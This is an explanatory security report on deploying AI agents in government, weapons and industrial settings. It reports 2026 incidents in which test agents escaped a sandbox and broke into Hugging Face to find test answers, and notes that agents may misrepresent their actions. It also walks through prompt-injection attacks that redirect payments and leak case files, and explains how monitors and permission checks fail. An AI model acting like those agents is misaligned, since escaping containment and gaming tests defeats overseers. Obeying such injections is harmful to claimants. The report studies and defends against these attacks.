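It is safer to assume that the enemy will eventually get a copy of a drone's AI model. Each drone should have its own passwords and radio keys, which the ground station can cancel if the drone is lost. The owner should leave out of the training data anything that must not be exposed, such as images that reveal a hidden camera's position. An assessor can test these precautions by giving a skilled team a working drone for two weeks and seeing what they extract. The team should also try to use what they find against a second drone.

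### One control loop, step by step

A hypothetical unarmed surveillance drone watches a supply road for a military unit. Its camera photographs the road, and a model labels what is in the images. A planner, which is conventional software, uses the labels and the operator's orders to decide where to fly. The autopilot turns that decision into motor commands, and the drone's new position changes the camera's view. This loop repeats several times a second. A radio link carries video to the operator and orders back to the drone.

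| Step | Attack | Requirement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A printed pattern disguises a truck, or a transmitter imitates satellite-navigation signals | Compare the camera with a thermal sensor, and the satellite position with the drone's own motion sensors | Mark the sighting as unconfirmed and navigate by motion sensors |
| Model | The enemy designs camouflage using a captured copy | Pass tests against people who keep changing the camouflage, at real flying heights | Send the picture without a label |
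| Planner | Decoy vehicles lure the drone away from the road | Enforce map limits and a battery reserve in code that the model cannot change | Return to the last approved route |
| Actuator | Malware from a maintenance laptop sends false motor commands | Accept only signed software, and limit speed and steepness of turns | Switch to a simple backup autopilot that holds level flight |
| Operator link | A jammer blocks the radio, or an attacker replays an old order | Authenticate and number every message | After 30 seconds without contact, fly home by a preset route |

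Each fallback has a drawback. Motion sensors gradually lose track of position, so the drone cannot navigate by them for long. A person has to look at an unlabelled picture, and the operator may be watching four other drones. Flying straight home could show the enemy where home is. Landing in a nearby field might be the safest option for people on the ground but put the model weights at the greatest risk.

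### Finding the fault between the parts

A drone could meet every requirement in the table and still be dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that analysing agentic systems component by component is insufficient, because the risk often comes from how the components interact. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its security extension, STPA-Sec.

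The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision or the capture of the drone, and the conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. For each command, they then identify when it would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how that could happen, including, in STPA-Sec, how an attacker could cause it.

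For the drone's "fly home" command, four questions produce four different problems:

- When is it unsafe not to give the command? The battery is low, and the drone keeps watching the road.
- When is it unsafe to give it? The route home crosses the path of another aircraft.
- When is it too early or too late? The planner waits until the battery can no longer reach home.
- When does it end too soon or go on too long? A jammer works in bursts, and each time the link returns the drone turns back to the road, until the battery is flat.

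The second problem could arise, for example, if the operator learns at 14:00 that a medical helicopter will be crossing the area until 14:20, and steers the drone manually to keep it clear. At 14:05 someone jams the link. Thirty seconds later the drone flies home by its preset route, through the helicopter's path.

Every component met its requirement. The link rejected false messages, the planner noticed the lost contact on time, and the autopilot flew accurately. A checklist would record that the drone has a working fallback for a lost link. But only the operator, not the planner, had information about the helicopter. The attacker needed only a jammer, and a rating based only on the video might have treated a lost link as a minor loss of availability.

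The analysis leads to a requirement missing from the table. The drone must store every temporary no-fly area on board, and the operator must not rely on one until the drone confirms receiving it. The planner must then check the route home against those areas, and the drone must circle at an agreed height if no route is clear.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, and it can only find problems in the system that the analysts drew. If nobody mentions the helicopter unit, it won't be in the diagram. The work also takes time from people who fly and repair the machine. That time seems justified for a drone that can hit a helicopter, but probably not for the letter sorter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for investigating incidents.

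### How the Defense Department treats weapons and edge devices

DoD counts weapon systems, including autonomous vehicles, as control systems. Their owners follow the full seven-step process, use DoD's security guide for control systems and comply with Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapons.

An edge device is a computer that runs the model where the data is produced, such as the one inside the drone. If the device has its own authorisation, the evidence on the model goes into the device's file. If DoD approved the device as a component of a larger system, the evidence goes into that system's file. Evidence on the same model in three kinds of device could therefore end up in three files, and someone would have to find all three after a capture. The guide's instructions for edge devices cover paperwork but not capture, although its appendix offers a control for tamper detection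 and its main text lists reverse engineering as a threat.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have cybersecurity and anti-tamper protection in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or outside interference. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, and relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Nobody can fully explain a large model's weights, so a programme that uses one can only partly meet this last requirement, for instance by recording the inputs, outputs and model version for each decision.

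The Department of Defense wants tests to show that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. It has required since 2012 that weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". For a vision model, testing with only a fixed set of decoys does not meet this standard.

A weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. In an annotated copy of the directive from CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2023) reads this as a ban on autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the weapon can only break off. Designers therefore need to know what breaking off involves for each weapon at each moment, because a missile, for example, cannot hover while it waits.

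The directive's best-known phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues, citing an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explain that this does not require manual control of the weapon. A person could assess the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three before its use, with some overlap between the two groups. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but must now notify Congress and give reasons within 30 days.

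All this comes from the directive's January 2023 edition, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March as the latest. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but there appears to be no public revision yet. The House and Senate drafts of the next defence act would also set rules for autonomous weapons, with more detail in the Senate draft.

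The revision could matter most for systems at the edge of the definition. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the surveillance drone, even if the drone's report leads directly to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The weapons rules would then cover cases like the disguised truck or the false police car, which seems right if nobody checks the label before firing.

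Military doctrine is moving towards less human checking of AI. Bloomberg journalists who reviewed targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 report that it envisions systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) has asked the department how it will stop adversaries from manipulating such weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths.

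Suppliers' terms are unlikely to close the gap. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department wants vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten current AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but monitoring is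 hard to add to a machine once it is in the field.

### Pumps, valves and power stations

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps in a waterworks or switches in a power grid. In December 2025 CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

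1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, and what it would mean for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and continual testing.
4. Build in oversight and safety, so that people can step in and the process can fail safely.

The agencies hold people responsible for safety and say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also worry that operators could lose the skill to run a plant by hand, which would make manual operation useless as the usual fallback.

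Suppose a waterworks uses a model to set the chlorine dose. A conventional controller could accept only doses between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre, which would prevent a sudden overdose whether the cause was an attacker or a mistake. It would not stop the model from holding the dose at 1 when dirty river water needed 2.5. Shutting off the chlorine would not be safe either, because people would keep drinking the water. The plant needs a sensor that the model doesn't use and a fixed dose that staff have practised switching to.

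### Does disconnection make a machine secure?

Owners of weapons and industrial equipment sometimes respond to these security concerns by saying that the machine isn't connected to any network. This does prevent some attacks, because an outsider can't send the model thousands of questions or copy its weights over the internet, and can't use a stolen password without physical access.

Disconnecting a machine from the internet does not block every attack. A camera can still pick up a printed pattern designed to mislead it, a drone can still receive false satellite-navigation signals, and malicious code or poisoned data may have arrived with the machine. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control network had no internet connection. It probably got in on a removable drive, and it showed operators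 normal readings while it did the damage.

Technicians also have to carry updates to air-gapped machines on removable drives. If they update each of 40 machines every month, a drive could introduce malware on 480 occasions a year. A fix released at a random point in the month waits about 15 days on average to be installed, and the central security team can't see what is happening on the machines until someone collects the logs. Skipping updates would avoid the risk of infection from the update drives, but it would leave known vulnerabilities unpatched.

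A one-way gateway is often better for a fixed plant. It lets readings out to the monitoring team and physically prevents anything from coming back. The joint principles also favour sending data out of the control network over giving an outside AI system a standing connection into it. Updates still need another route, with a scan on a separate machine and a signature check before installation.

An official who is told that a system is disconnected should ask for a list of everything that can still carry data into it, including drives, maintenance laptops, spare parts, radio signals and whatever its sensors can detect. An assessor can then check the machine against the list and look for anything missing from it, such as a modem that a contractor installed but did not report.

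## Limiting what a deployed model can reach and do

A list of everything that can carry data into a machine, like the one an assessor would check for a disconnected drone, helps an agency find how an attacker could get in. The agency also has to decide how much a model can do once something has gone wrong. The usual design rule is that security should hold even if the model misbehaves. In SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, Amazon engineer Eric Brandwine said that security boundaries must be in the infrastructure, "outside the agent's reasoning", where an agent cannot override them.

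Better training makes a model less likely to take a harmful action, while limiting its access reduces the damage such an action can do. The benefits agency's case agent, which reads letters and emails and updates case records, had an expected loss of $1,200 a month. If better training halved the rate at which the agent followed hidden instructions, the expected loss would fall to $600, but the worst case would still be 300 redirected payments worth $360,000. If the agency instead let each letter change only one case, the worst case would fall to about $2,400, whichever model it used.

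Limits also work regardless of why an agent attempts a harmful action. An agent whose account lacks permission to change update settings cannot disable security updates, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it is only trying to maximise uptime. By contrast, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that defences based on a model's learned behaviour generally offer no hard security guarantees.

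People can make mistakes when they write the limits or the code that enforces them. Limits also don't improve the decisions a model is allowed to make, so a case agent could still lose a valid claim by filing it under the wrong name. An agency therefore needs a well-behaved model too, but shouldn't rely on it to prevent a disaster.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The fullest official advice on limiting agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published on 1 May 2026. They describe five kinds of risk:

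- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration: the organisation sets the system up unsafely, for example by checking permissions only when the system starts.
- Behaviour: an agent misreads a request, pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or follows an attacker's instructions.
- Structure: a failure spreads through connected agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and others accept it.
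- Accountability: several agents contribute to a decision, and nobody can work out which of them caused the mistake.

Most real failures would involve more than one of these risks. The procurement agent that an attacker used to approve payments had too much access (privilege), which the organisation had reviewed only at launch (design). Other agents trusted its outputs (structure), and the records looked legitimate because they carried its name (accountability). A better-trained model might not have helped, since the attacker used access the agent should never have had.

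The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that no agent should ever have broad or unrestricted access. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would, taken literally, rule out the case agent. But they also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect that some organisations will give agents riskier tasks. An authorising official asked to approve the case agent despite this advice needs to know what each safeguard would stop.

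### One email, step by step

In a hypothetical attack, a claimant appears to email a new address for case 4417. Hidden text in the attachment also tells the agent to change the bank details on case 4417, change them on 299 other cases, and email copies of the case files to an outside address. The model follows all of these instructions.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. The case database would then refuse any program not on the register. Staff could also shut off the case agent without disconnecting the staff assistant, which they couldn't do if the two shared an account. But this check doesn't stop the malicious instructions, because the hijacked agent is on the register and presents its own valid keys.

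An agent's identity also doesn't show who asked it to act. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The benefits agency should therefore attach the source of each request to every action the agent takes on it, and a request from a public email should never carry a caseworker's authority.

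**Short-lived credentials.** When the agent opens the email, the agency's systems could issue a credential that works only for case 4417 and expires after ten minutes. Someone who stole it could use it for at most ten minutes, while a stolen password that staff change annually could work for up to a year. But a hijacked agent already has the credential, and ten minutes is enough time for it to change a bank account.

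The guidance recommends that a central service outside the agent check identity and permission at each request. For this email, the service would allow changes only to case 4417 and refuse all 299 changes to other cases. The refusals would also be a useful warning.

Checking permissions only once is risky. In the guidance's customer support scenario, an agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component. The attacker can then reach account functions that should require a new check each time, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

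The check must also cover the exact action to be carried out. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the agent can only propose an action. A policy service approves the complete request, including the recipient, and a separate program carries it out only if the request has not changed since approval. If a hijacked agent gets approval to write to a claimant and then substitutes another address, the program does not send the message.

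Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and 629 prompt injection test cases. With a small OpenAI model, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without a defence and 0.64% of the time (4 of 629) with SecureClaw. SecureClaw also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70% to 61%. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a request can satisfy a policy that is too coarse and still be wrong. The change to the bank details on case 4417 is an example, since claimants do change banks.

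**A list of allowed tools.** The case agent needs to read letters, look up a case, update an address, propose new bank details and send standard replies. It doesn't need a web browser, a tool that deletes records, or one that sends any file to any address. Without that last tool, it can't follow the instruction in the hidden text to email the case files. The agencies recommend listing approved versions as well as approved tools, because a supplier's update can add functions that nobody has reviewed.

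An agent can still do harm with a tool it is allowed to use. In many systems, standard replies include free text, where an agent could put another claimant's diagnosis. Building replies only from fixed sentences would prevent this but would make the agent less helpful. According to the guidance, agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A developer could exploit this by describing a malicious tool as the best and safest available, so the agencies want all descriptions to follow a plain, standard format.

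**Network isolation** should restrict the agent's server to connecting only to the case database and the mail system. If a flaw in one of its tools let the agent try to upload files to an attacker's website, the network would block the connection. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, so a hijacked agent can't delete the evidence. Isolation doesn't stop misuse of the connections an agent needs to do its work.

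**Human approval.** The safeguards so far have stopped two of the three malicious instructions. The third, a change to the bank details on case 4417, looks like an ordinary request. The agencies recommend human approval where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. An agent that made this decision itself might classify a new bank account as a minor correction.

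If the reviewer approves the change by mistake, the agency can still roll it back by restoring the old bank details, provided it kept them. This works until the evening payment run. To allow more time, the agency could hold the first payment to any new account for three days and write to the claimant's old address in the meantime. The hold would leave some claimants short of money, so the agency would need a way to release urgent payments.

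Rollback doesn't recover money from a closed account, and it can erase good work. If staff have corrected 40 records since the agent's mistake, restoring last night's copy of the database would undo their corrections. The agency should be able to reverse one agent's changes without undoing anyone else's, including any notes the agent saved for later use. Otherwise a false note could lead the agent to repeat the change.

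### How much a human reviewer helps

The case agent's illustrative attack rate was 0.5 successes a month. If a reviewer catches 90% of the malicious changes, 10% get through:

```
0.5 successes a month × 10% missed = 0.05 a month
1 / 0.05                           = one every 20 months
```

This relies on the doubtful assumptions that reviewers stay attentive and that whatever fooled the model doesn't also make them more likely to miss the change.

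Reviewers may lose attention because malicious requests are so rare. If 400 of the agency's 10,000 monthly letters ask for new bank details, a reviewer sees about 19 requests a day but a malicious one only every two months. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Checking bank forms is a different task, but the agency's malicious requests are even rarer, at about 1 in 800. If reviewers missed 30% of them, one attack would succeed about every seven months.

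Approvals also take up reviewers' time. At three minutes each, 19 bank changes take about an hour a day. If the agency required approval for everything the agent did with all 476 daily letters, reviewers would need nearly 24 hours a day, the work of at least three full-time staff. Some would probably start to click "approve" without reading. Requiring approval less often may therefore better protect the actions that matter.

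The errors may not be independent either, because the attacker's text can mislead both the person and the model. If the approval screen shows the agent's summary, it may include a planted sentence such as "the claimant confirmed this change by phone". A second reviewer who reads the same summary adds little protection. It would be safer for ordinary software to display the original email next to the old and new account numbers. For large payments, a clerk could phone the claimant on a number on file before the email arrived.

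An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch bad requests by adding harmless fake ones to the queue. If they catch 18 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Continuing to add fakes would narrow that range and might also help reviewers stay alert, because they would find something more often.

Approval can't compensate for a much higher attack rate. In the earlier example of attackers who adapt, 20 attacks succeeded each month, and a reviewer who caught 90% of them would still let two through. The agency would need to reduce the number of malicious requests that reach the reviewer, for instance by accepting new bank details only through a website where claimants log in.

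### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The safeguards described so far apply to an agent that both reads untrusted text and decides what to do. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, assigns these tasks to two separate language models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, such as a date or an address, but has no tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against security policies before each use of a tool.

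In the benefits agency, a supervisor might ask CaMeL to process the day's address changes. The privileged model would write a program that opens each letter, uses the quarantined model to extract the case number and new address, and updates the record. Hidden text about bank details could corrupt the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that changes bank details, and the hidden text can't add one.

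The hidden text could still affect the values. If the text makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the program will store that address unless a policy forbids it. If the supervisor instead asks for the day's bank changes, a forged letter will supply a false account number to a program that is meant to accept account numbers from letters.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, their successor to CaMeL. They repeated each task three times and combined each with nine attacks. The table shows their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

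| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, security policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, security policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, security policies on | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

The attack totals for CaMeL are lower because some runs didn't finish. Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks even without policies. Turning the policies on stopped the rest but prevented CaMeL from doing almost half the tasks it could do without them, because many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted information. Paying a bill, for example, means sending money to the account number on the bill.

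Randori avoids most of this loss by letting the planning model mark certain untrusted values as acceptable before it has seen any of them. It also runs each task on made-up data first, so it can correct its program without using anything an attacker might have written. Both successful attacks on it involved the same task, in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues consider this outside what such defences can prevent, because the agent did what the user asked. A forged request to change bank details is the same kind of attack, so the benefits agency would still need human approval for such changes even with the best of these designs.

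The near-zero attack success rates are also partly due to easy tests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the task would never use, so a fixed plan was generally enough to defeat it.

Some evidence suggests that defences lose more of their usefulness on less predictable work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change as the agent works. Under attack, a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks but only 53.4% of AgentDyn's, where attacks also succeeded more than four times as often. CaMeL may have particular difficulty with such tasks because it fixes its plan in advance. If a letter about a new address also reports that the claimant's husband has died, a person would start the bereavement procedure, but a program written before anyone read the letter may have no step for it.

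*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because it writes longer programs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes another successor, which applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. With an extra layer of checks, it processed 6.57 times as much text as an undefended agent, which adds to its cost. Some attacks based on fake cookie notices and altered images still got past it.

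### When several protected agents work together

Many systems split a job among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

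Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool returned. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents:

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
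| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Attack success rates varied widely between models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show that it is immune, since adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model in large public tests. Their defense also inherits a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, whose software sometimes loses track of which values depend on untrusted data.

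On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. The two strongest models lost less, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. If that trend continues, this kind of protection will reduce task completion less as models improve, so an agency that rejects it now has good reason to reconsider it at each re-authorisation.

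The same failure could occur in the benefits agency if the case agent treated the letter sorter's summaries as trusted instructions. The agency could reduce this risk without CaMeL by passing the sorter's output in labelled fields, such as case number and letter type, and having ordinary software reject any value that doesn't fit its field. Free-text summaries would need much more care.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

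Several incidents in 2026, all during tests, showed that isolation can fail. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its most capable models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be separate from the internet and from OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agents' only permitted internet access was through an OpenAI-hosted service for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

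According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents' actions were an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test. No outside attacker had hijacked them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

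The agents used the package service both to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other, so two barriers that may have looked separate depended on the same software. One of OpenAI's lessons is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent. For the benefits agency, this could mean that the mail system shouldn't also decide which recipients the agent may write to and hold the only copy of the logs. An assessor can ask, for each safeguard, which others would fail with it.

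Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). People believed the models were isolated, but they were not, because the tests were misconfigured. An agency can check whether its own agent is isolated by running a small program inside the agent's environment every day that tries to reach an outside address, and raising an alarm if it succeeds.

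The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. The affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each, so a safeguard designed for one isolated mistake at a time may be too weak.

These figures are not estimates of how often a government agent would break out, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, one of the models was an unreleased research model, and the task was to find and exploit security flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed in July that the test did not reflect normal deployment. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The case agent has a much narrower job, and it has little reason to look for flaws in a server when it is handling a letter about housing benefit.

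A government deployment is more exposed in other ways. The case agent holds real claimants' details and real permissions, strangers write to it every day, and it may run for years. An agency that downloads a model's weights doesn't automatically get the guardrails that a supplier builds into its own service. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The July break-in is good evidence that a capable agent can get through a barrier its designers trusted, but not that an ordinary office agent is likely to try.

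### How much an agent should do alone

The case for giving agents more autonomy rests partly on speed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Kevin Walsh, a director at the Government Accountability Office, says that if attackers use agents, defenders will have to respond at the same speed with the same tools, and that working out the guardrails will be critical. An agent that has to wait until morning for approval is of little use against an overnight intrusion. The Australian Signals Directorate also sees agents as a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders.

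Delay is also a drawback outside cyber defence. If human approval adds two days to each change of address, 1,000 people a month might wait that much longer for their letters. Clerks make mistakes too, so comparing an agent with a perfect clerk would be unfair.

A defensive agent can act quickly without having unlimited permission. An agency could let it disconnect a suspicious laptop for 30 minutes without asking anyone, because staff can easily undo that. The agency could also require the agent to check with a person before disconnecting more than five machines, since an attacker might otherwise trick it into shutting down the whole office. Deleting accounts or permanently changing firewall rules could require approval.

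The official advice also allows more autonomy than the line about low-risk tasks suggests. The May guidance recommends deploying agents in phases and gradually increasing their access and independence. In July the Australian Signals Directorate again told organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand only as confidence and assurance mature. It is harder to decide how much evidence an agency needs before it expands an agent's role.

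A clean record in routine use is weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks. If reviewers check 3,000 of the case agent's address changes and find no errors, its true error rate on similar letters is probably below 0.1%. But at the earlier rate of 1 hostile letter in 1,000, only about three of those letters would be attacks, so reviewers would learn very little about how the agent copes with attackers. They would need tests with adaptive attacks to find out.

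It also makes more sense to classify actions than whole agents. The case agent could file letters and send fixed acknowledgements on its own from the start, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. After a successful trial, it could change most addresses on its own, with a notice to the old address, but not for claimants hiding from violent relatives. Changes to bank details should still require human approval even after years without an incident, because the money may be gone before anyone notices a mistake. This approach departs from the literal advice to keep agents away from sensitive work, and an authorising official who accepts the departure should record it in writing. An agency that can't enforce permissions separately for each action should follow the stricter advice.

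## Monitoring a deployed model and responding to incidents

Permissions and approval steps limit the harm an agent can do, but some harmful actions will still get through. The agency then has to notice them, work out what happened and repair the damage, using records it began keeping before the incident.

### What the log must hold

Suppose a claimant phones the benefits agency to say that her payment never arrived, and a clerk finds that the case agent proposed a new bank account for her two weeks ago. An investigator would want a record like this:

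```
time         14:02:11, task 88213
input        email to case 4417, one attachment (copy kept)
read         case file 4417; note 52 from an earlier session
tool call    propose_bank_change(case 4417, account ending 093)
permission   allowed by rule 12: this case only, expires 14:12
model        weights 7c1e, instructions version 31
approver     J. Osei, approved 15:40
```

The investigator can search the email for hidden text, but the log must list every source the agent read because the malicious instruction may have been in note 52 instead. The permission line shows which rule allowed the request, and the model version shows whether the fault could still be present after last week's update. The approver can explain what was on the screen at 15:40.

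The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that logs include changes to an agent's privileges, messages between agents and the agent's internal reasoning. An agent may start other agents, so each record also needs the number of the original task. Tools may work outside the monitored system, so the agent's log might show a request to send an email while only the mail system's log shows who received it.

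Internal reasoning is the text a model produces while it works through a task. It can be useful evidence, but according to the guidance, agents may misrepresent their actions. If the reasoning mentions an address update but the database shows a new bank account, the mismatch should set off an alert.

An agent must not be able to write to its own log, even if hijacking seems unlikely, because an agent told to free disk space could delete the log. The software that passes the agent's requests to its tools should write the log instead and store it where the agent's account can't change it. The guidance also calls for holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. An assessor can test this setup by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to alter a line of the log.

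Logs also contain text written by attackers. If the agency uses a second language model to read the logs, an instruction hidden in a logged email could hijack that model too, so the second model shouldn't be able to dismiss alerts.

### Why reconstruction is hard

If a large agency's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day and each record is 200 kilobytes, the log grows by 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year. Storing that much is affordable, but searching it is slow, and much of it may be repetition. An agent may use the same case file in ten steps, and a simple log would keep ten copies of it. The agency can save space by storing the file once and recording its hash at each step.

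Repeating an input to see whether a fault recurs, as investigators often do with conventional software, works poorly with a language model because its outputs vary and a rare fault may not recur even in 20 attempts. Small changes in what the model reads can also change the result, for example if someone has since deleted a saved note. The log therefore has to contain the model's original output. Repeating the task helps only to estimate how often the fault occurs.

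### Why most alerts are false

Nobody can read 100,000 records a day, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the recorded actions are harmful, and that the software flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones.

```
True alerts:      10 × 90%     = 9
False alerts:     99,990 × 1%  = about 1,000
Share that are real:  9 / 1,009 = 0.9%
```

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly. At five minutes per alert, checking them would take 84 hours a day, the work of 10 or 11 people, who would soon expect every alert to be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the alerts to be real at the same detection rate.

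Sorting actions by risk makes the alerts more useful, because harmful actions are probably more common in some kinds of work. In this example, the monitor works exactly as before:

| Tier | Actions a day | Harmful actions | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: bank details, bulk changes, emails to new addresses | 500 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 | 52% |
| Medium: address changes | 9,500 | 2 | 1.8 | 95 | 1.9% |
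| Low: filing letters, fixed acknowledgements | 90,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 900 | 0.2% |

Staff who start with the high tier can check its roughly ten alerts in under an hour and find more than half of the day's harmful actions.

The agency can also adjust the monitor for each tier. It might accept a 5% false-alarm rate in the high tier to detect 99% of harmful actions, but detect only 50% in the low tier, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Staff would then get about 173 alerts a day instead of 1,009, and the monitor would catch 8.7 harmful actions instead of 9.

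This works less well if attackers aim for the low tier, for example by having urgent letters labelled as routine. But the monitor has several chances to detect a large attack. If five related actions each have an independent 50% chance of setting off an alert, there is a 97% chance of at least one alert. The software should group alerts by the letter or task that led to them, so that staff can see which ones are related.

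According to the guidance, monitors tuned to an agent's normal behaviour can fail to raise an alert when someone uses the agent's stolen credentials.

### The response, in order

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to prepare and test procedures for a compromised agent, and to assign responsibility clearly. The benefits agency could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who may order it | What must be ready beforehand |
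|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend the agent | The security analyst on duty, without asking anyone | A tested switch that the agent can't control |
| 2. Revoke its credentials | The analyst on duty or the security operations manager | A list of every key and account the agent uses |
| 3. Preserve evidence | The incident lead, with legal advice | Separate storage and a way to copy the agent's working memory |
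| 4. Restore a known version | The system owner, with the authorising official if the risk has changed | Approved copies of the model, instructions and tools, and a record of the agent's changes to data |
| 5. Move to manual work | The head of benefits processing | Trained clerks and a list of the most urgent tasks |
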